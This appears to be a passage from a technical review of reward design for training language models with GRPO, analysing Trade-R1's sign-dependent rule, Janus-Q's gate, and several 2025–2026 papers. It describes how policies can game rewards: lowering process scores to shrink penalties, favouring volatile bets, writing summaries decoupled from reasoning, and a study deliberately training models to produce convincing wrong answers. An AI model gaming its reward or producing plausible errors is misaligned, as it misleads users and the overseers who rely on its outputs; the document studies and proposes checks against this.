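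Only the plain product gives a lower reward for a higher process score when the outcome is negative. Adding a quality bonus only to successes removes the incentive to reduce a penalty by doing worse work, but careful work on a failed attempt earns nothing extra.

The shifted product, (r + c) × s, needs a constant c larger than the worst possible loss. Such a c is easy to choose when outcomes are ±1. But with c = 2, a careful failure earns 0.90 while a careless success earns 0.60, and at s = 0 success and failure earn the same. Stock returns have no fixed worst case. If a designer sets c = 20 to cover a 20-point loss, raising s by 0.1 adds 2 points to the reward of a portfolio that only matches the index. Limiting r to a fixed range first, by clipping it or applying a sigmoid, allows a smaller c.

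*Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate in the reward for a model that trades on news. The model reads about an event, classifies it, and predicts which way and how far a share price will move. If the price moves the opposite way, the model gets a fixed penalty and the gate blocks every other part of the reward, including a small score for the form of its reasoning, so nothing else in the answer can reduce the penalty. The drawback is that the penalty is the same whether the share moves by 1 per cent or 20.

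One part of the *Janus-Q* reward can still slightly favor naming the wrong type of event. A wrong type multiplies the trading profit by a discount between 0 and 1. Because that profit is net of trading costs, a correct call on a tiny price move can lose money, and the discount then makes the loss smaller. A separate penalty for naming the wrong type may outweigh this benefit.

### How Trade-R1's rule treats gains and losses

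Sun and colleagues multiply gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s. With |r| for the size of the return regardless of its sign, their rule is

- r + |r| × (s − 0.5) for gains;
- r + |r| × (s − 1) for losses.

The slope in s is |r| in both cases, so raising s by 0.1 adds 0.4 points to the reward after either a 4-point gain or a 4-point loss. The average incentive to raise s is therefore positive however likely a loss is. With outcomes of ±1, it is 1 at every success rate p, compared with 2p − 1 for the plain product.

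The incentive to pick well also stays the same when the reasons are poor, because a gain and a loss of the same size differ in reward by 2.5 × |r| at every value of s. Under the plain product, that difference shrinks as s falls.

The reward weights quality in proportion to |r|, the size of the return. GRPO removes part of this weighting when it divides by the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts for a prompt choose the same portfolio and differ only in their reasons, the division cancels |r|, so a day with a 5-point return produces the same advantages as one with a half-point return. The size of the return matters only when the rollouts choose different portfolios.

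For tasks with outcomes of ±1, the rule turns out to be an additive reward. Right answers earn 0.5 + s and wrong ones earn s − 2, so both fit the formula

1.25r + s − 0.75

GRPO ignores added constants and overall scale, so on mathematics problems Trade-R1's rule gives the same advantages as r + 0.8s. It therefore has the additive reward's weaknesses too. For example, raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 makes up for a drop of 28 percentage points in the success rate. The rule differs from addition only when outcomes vary in size.

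### A payment for volatility

The rule subtracts 0.5 from s for gains but 1 for losses. This has a side effect that Sun and colleagues do not discuss, and the calculation below is not from their paper.

Take a bet whose average return is zero, and suppose that s does not depend on whether it wins. Gains and losses then each account for half of the average size of the return, E|r|. The bet's average reward is

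½ × E|r| × (s − 0.5) + ½ × E|r| × (s − 1) = E|r| × (s − 0.75)

When s is above 0.75, this is positive and grows with the size of the bet. A policy with good reasons thus earns more for taking bigger gambles, even if they make no money on average. For a bet with average return m, the formula becomes

1.25m + (s − 0.75) × E|r|

When s = 0.95, the rule multiplies gains by 1.45 and losses by only 1.05, so it can favor a volatile portfolio over a steady one with a higher average return. A steady portfolio that is equally likely to beat the index by 2 points or trail it by 1 has an average return of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.925. A volatile portfolio that is equally likely to gain or lose 8 points has an average return of zero but an average reward of 1.6.

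Below s = 0.75, volatility lowers the average reward instead of raising it. But the untrained model already scored 0.897 on Chinese stocks, so Trade-R1's policy was probably above that threshold from the start.

GRPO reduces this incentive and can remove it. Suppose seven rollouts match the index and earn zero, while the eighth takes an even bet. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 if it wins and −2.65 if it loses, regardless of the multipliers, and these average to zero. If the other seven rewards differ from one another, part of the incentive remains, because the standard deviation no longer depends only on the eighth reward.

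Using r + |r| × (s − 1) for both gains and losses removes the payment at its source. This is the variant in the last row of the table, and its average reward is

m − (1 − s) × E|r|

Under this variant, a bet with an average return of zero never has a positive average reward. At s = 0.95, the average reward is 0.425 for the steady portfolio and −0.4 for the volatile one. Trade-R1's rule is the same, except that it adds half of every gain to the reward.

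The variant's drawback is that it makes nearly all bets unattractive to a policy with poor reasons. If s = 0.5 and the average return is a quarter of the average absolute return, the expected reward is negative. The policy could do better by buying the largest companies and staying close to the index, so it might not learn to pick shares before its reasons improve. A weight λ below 1, as in r + λ × |r| × (s − 1), reduces this penalty but also weakens the incentive for good reasons.

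### What the drawdowns show

A *drawdown* is a fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low. Sun and colleagues report the largest one in each test. If the sign-dependent rule had made the policy seek volatility, its drawdowns should be deeper. The last two columns give a rough index of volatility, which is each return divided by its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility).

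| Training reward | Largest drawdown, China (%) | Largest drawdown, US (%) | Volatility index, China | Volatility index, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 9.84 ± 1.19 | 5.06 ± 0.85 | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| r | 10.86 ± 0.11 | 5.61 ± 0.38 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| r + 2s | 11.97 ± 0.35 | 5.88 ± 0.54 | 12.8 | 7.7 |
| Sign-dependent | 12.04 ± 0.13 | 5.40 ± 0.82 | 12.4 | 7.9 |

In China, the sign-dependent model had the deepest drawdown, but the additive model's was almost as deep, even though its formula does not reward volatility. In the US, the sign-dependent model had the shallowest drawdown of the three trained models. The volatility index shows no clear effect either.

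These figures cannot settle the question, because the drawdowns include falls in the market as a whole, while the reward depends on returns relative to the index. The test also smoothed out swings by combining portfolios from many investment styles and spreading the money over ten overlapping holding periods. In training, each style's portfolio earned its own reward. A direct test would compare the average size of those single-style excess returns across the three rewards.

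### Does the rule reduce noise?

Sun and colleagues justify their rule partly by arguing that it makes training less noisy. When a careless pick makes money by luck, s is close to 0 and the rule halves the gain, which cuts its variance to a quarter. When a careful pick makes money, the rule multiplies the gain by up to 1.5, which they describe as amplifying the signal. They conclude that the rule improves the signal-to-noise ratio.

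But the multiplier applies to the whole return, including the part due to luck. At s = 1, it multiplies the variance of a gain by 2.25. The trained model's process score in China averaged 0.974, so most of its gains must have had a multiplier near 1.5. The argument also leaves out the noise in losses. The rule doubles a careless pick's loss, which quadruples its variance, even if the loss was only bad luck.

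For an even bet of ±x, the two possible rewards are 2.5x apart at every value of s, so their standard deviation is 1.25x, compared with x for the return alone. The rule also multiplies the average return m by 1.25, so signal and noise grow by the same factor. For bets like this, any advantage over training on returns alone must come from directly rewarding good reasons.

### Teaching plausible errors

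Rewarding good process on failed attempts may teach the policy to write wrong answers that look right, and these can mislead a reader more than obvious mistakes would.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A wrong answer in a valid format earned 1 plus two bonuses for the apparent quality of its reasoning, one from a reward model and one from a judge. A right answer earned only the judge's bonus, and an invalid format earned −1. After training, the reward model's scores for the wrong answers were mostly positive and close to those for correct answers. In one example, it gave +3.34 to a wrong answer from the trained model, +3.21 to a correct answer and −3.13 to an ordinary wrong one. The errors also shifted from faulty logic to false facts and misused theorems within a coherent argument.

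Di and colleagues deliberately rewarded wrong answers more than right ones, so their result does not show that an ordinary additive reward would have the same effect. But the two rewards become similar on prompts where every rollout fails, because the advantages then depend only on how highly the scorer rates the reasoning. A policy that keeps failing at a problem can therefore still learn to give more convincing reasoning for its wrong answers.

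The scorer in this experiment was reasonably good. Given one right and one wrong answer to a problem, it picked the right one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4.1. The trained model still produced errors that the scorer rated highly.

The case for rewarding good work on failures is stronger in stock picking than in mathematics. A losing portfolio may have been chosen for sound reasons and lost money through bad luck. If the final answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, there must be an error somewhere, and a perfect process score means that the scorer missed it.

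Di and colleagues paired convincing errors with correct answers and trained other models to prefer the correct ones. For three models already trained with reinforcement learning, this raised the average score on seven tests by about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

### Withdrawing blame without giving credit

A more cautious approach spares the good parts of a failed attempt from punishment without rewarding them. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu et al., 2025) does this by scoring right and wrong answers under separate rules. Its models write a long passage of reasoning, with false starts and corrections, followed by a short answer that summarises the final line of argument.

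When the answer is wrong, a second model compares each step of the reasoning with the summary. Steps that match belong to the argument that failed, so they keep the full negative advantage. The other steps, which may or may not be sound, get an advantage of zero. No part of a wrong answer can gain a positive advantage by looking good.

When the answer is right, correct steps keep the full advantage from the outcome, and mistaken steps lose some of it, in proportion to the share of right answers in the group. The policy can therefore explore hard problems with little penalty for false starts, but it learns to avoid false starts on easy problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the policy isn't trained to produce plausible wrong answers.

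The second model only has to match passages of text, not check the mathematics. Replacing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one barely changed the results. The method is coarse because it penalizes the whole failed argument even if only one step was wrong.

The method may also give a policy a new way to avoid penalties. He et al. assume that the summary reflects the reasoning. If a policy wrote a summary unrelated to its reasoning, few steps would match and most of the reasoning would go unpenalized. They do not report that this happened, but a designer could watch for it by tracking the share of matched steps in wrong answers.

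The table shows their ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two mathematics competitions, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 22.5 | – |
| Both rules | 33.1 | 25.6 | 140 |
| Only the rule for right answers | 32.0 | 22.3 | 90 |
| Only the rule for wrong answers | 30.0 | 25.0 | 58 |

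On the harder 2025 problems, nearly all the gain seems to come from the rule for wrong answers. However, the three runs had different amounts of training, and each competition has only 30 problems.

### Should designers avoid negative rewards?

Multiplying by s can never favour worse work if no outcome reward is negative, which a designer can ensure by replacing every penalty with zero. But Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev found in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) that negative rewards can affect training in other ways.

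Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B were trained to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flow diagrams. A valid diagram received the average of three scores between 0 and 1. The syntactic score measured how well the diagram followed 16 rules of the diagram language, the pragmatic score measured how simple it was to read, and the semantic score measured how closely it matched a reference diagram. An invalid diagram received −1 in one version of the reward and 0 in the other. The training algorithm compared four diagrams for each description, much as GRPO does.

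The table shows the results on 105 test descriptions. "Fine-tuned" models had first learned from example diagrams, and "general" ones had not.

| Model and starting point | Reward for an invalid diagram | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned | −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
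| Llama, fine-tuned | 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen, general | −1 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |
| Qwen, general | 0 | 0.784 | 0.935 | 0.598 | 97 |
| Llama, general | −1 | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Llama, general | 0 | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.583 | 76 |

Without the penalty, the fine-tuned Qwen model learned to draw almost the same simple diagram for every description. Each diagram followed about 12 of the 16 rules, and the syntactic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002. The penalty made almost no difference to the fine-tuned Llama model. When Llama started without fine-tuning, only the version with the penalty had a poor syntactic score.

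Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept Qwen's diagrams varied because different descriptions need different structures to be valid. Their figures make this doubtful, since the single template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions and the varied diagrams were valid for fewer. They also suggest that fine-tuning had already trained Llama to avoid invalid diagrams, but the fine-tuned model produced only 36 valid ones before reinforcement learning.

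The template also wasn't the best way to earn reward when there was no penalty. If invalid diagrams count as zero, it averages about 0.75 on the test set, while the diagrams from the model trained with the penalty average 0.76. Qwen seems to have got stuck on a worse solution.

Group comparison is another possible explanation. Suppose that three valid diagrams score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 and the fourth is invalid. The invalid one gets an advantage of about −1.7 whether its reward is 0 or −1. But the −1 penalty increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams from 0.31 to 0.13. Removing the penalty therefore gives the quality scores more influence early in training, and simplicity is probably the easiest of them to improve. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

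In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to write hints that help a larger one answer questions about images. A hint earned +1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0 for leaving a right answer right, −1 for spoiling a right answer, and −0.5 for failing to correct a wrong one. They set the penalty for failing to correct a wrong answer at −0.5 rather than −1 because the larger penalty seemed to make the hints too assertive, which spoiled more right answers.

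But the larger model's original answer to each question is either right or wrong, so the hints in a group can earn only two rewards. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of +1 and −0.5 produce the same advantages as +1 and −1, so that difference can't explain the improvement Hou and colleagues saw. They may have used a version of GRPO without that division, or the improvement may be due to chance.

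Neither the diagram penalty nor the hint penalties cause penalty evasion, because no process score multiplies them. A designer can keep negative rewards for failures as long as they stay outside the product, but has to test whether they help the model in question.

### Checks before and during training

The simplest check is to increase s while holding the outcome fixed and see whether the reward rises. The test should cover large and small successes, zero, and small and large failures. If any score can be negative, the test should include negative values of it too.

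Tests of a formula should use the final number that the training algorithm receives, after any centring, rescaling or clipping. *Janus-Q*, for example, clips the trading profit after applying the discount for a wrong event type, so the discount lowers the reward for small profits but not for large ones. If the limit is 5 points and the discount multiplies profit by 0.8, a profit of 10 points earns 5 whether or not the model named the right event type.

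The designer should run the same test on advantages, using made-up groups in which every answer succeeds, every answer fails, or the outcomes are mixed. Among answers with the same outcome, better work should have a higher advantage. If outcomes vary in size, the designer can also test two bets with the same average return but different spreads, which would have shown that Trade-R1's rule rewards volatility.

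Average scores can hide a collapse during training. The Qwen model that drew one template had a high pragmatic score and more valid diagrams than its counterpart. But its scores varied very little across different descriptions, so a designer should record the spread as well as the mean. Designers can also catch plausible errors by reading a sample of failed answers with high process scores, or by giving them to a judge that was not used in training.

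To detect penalty evasion, a designer can record the average process score separately for positive and negative outcomes, then compare the gap with the untrained model's gap on the same prompts. Under r × s, Trade-R1's process scores were 0.133 lower on losses than on profits. If the untrained model's scores were already 0.10 lower on losses, training would have added only 0.033 to the gap. A model trained on r alone is a useful second control, and grouping prompts by the untrained model's success rate makes the test more precise.
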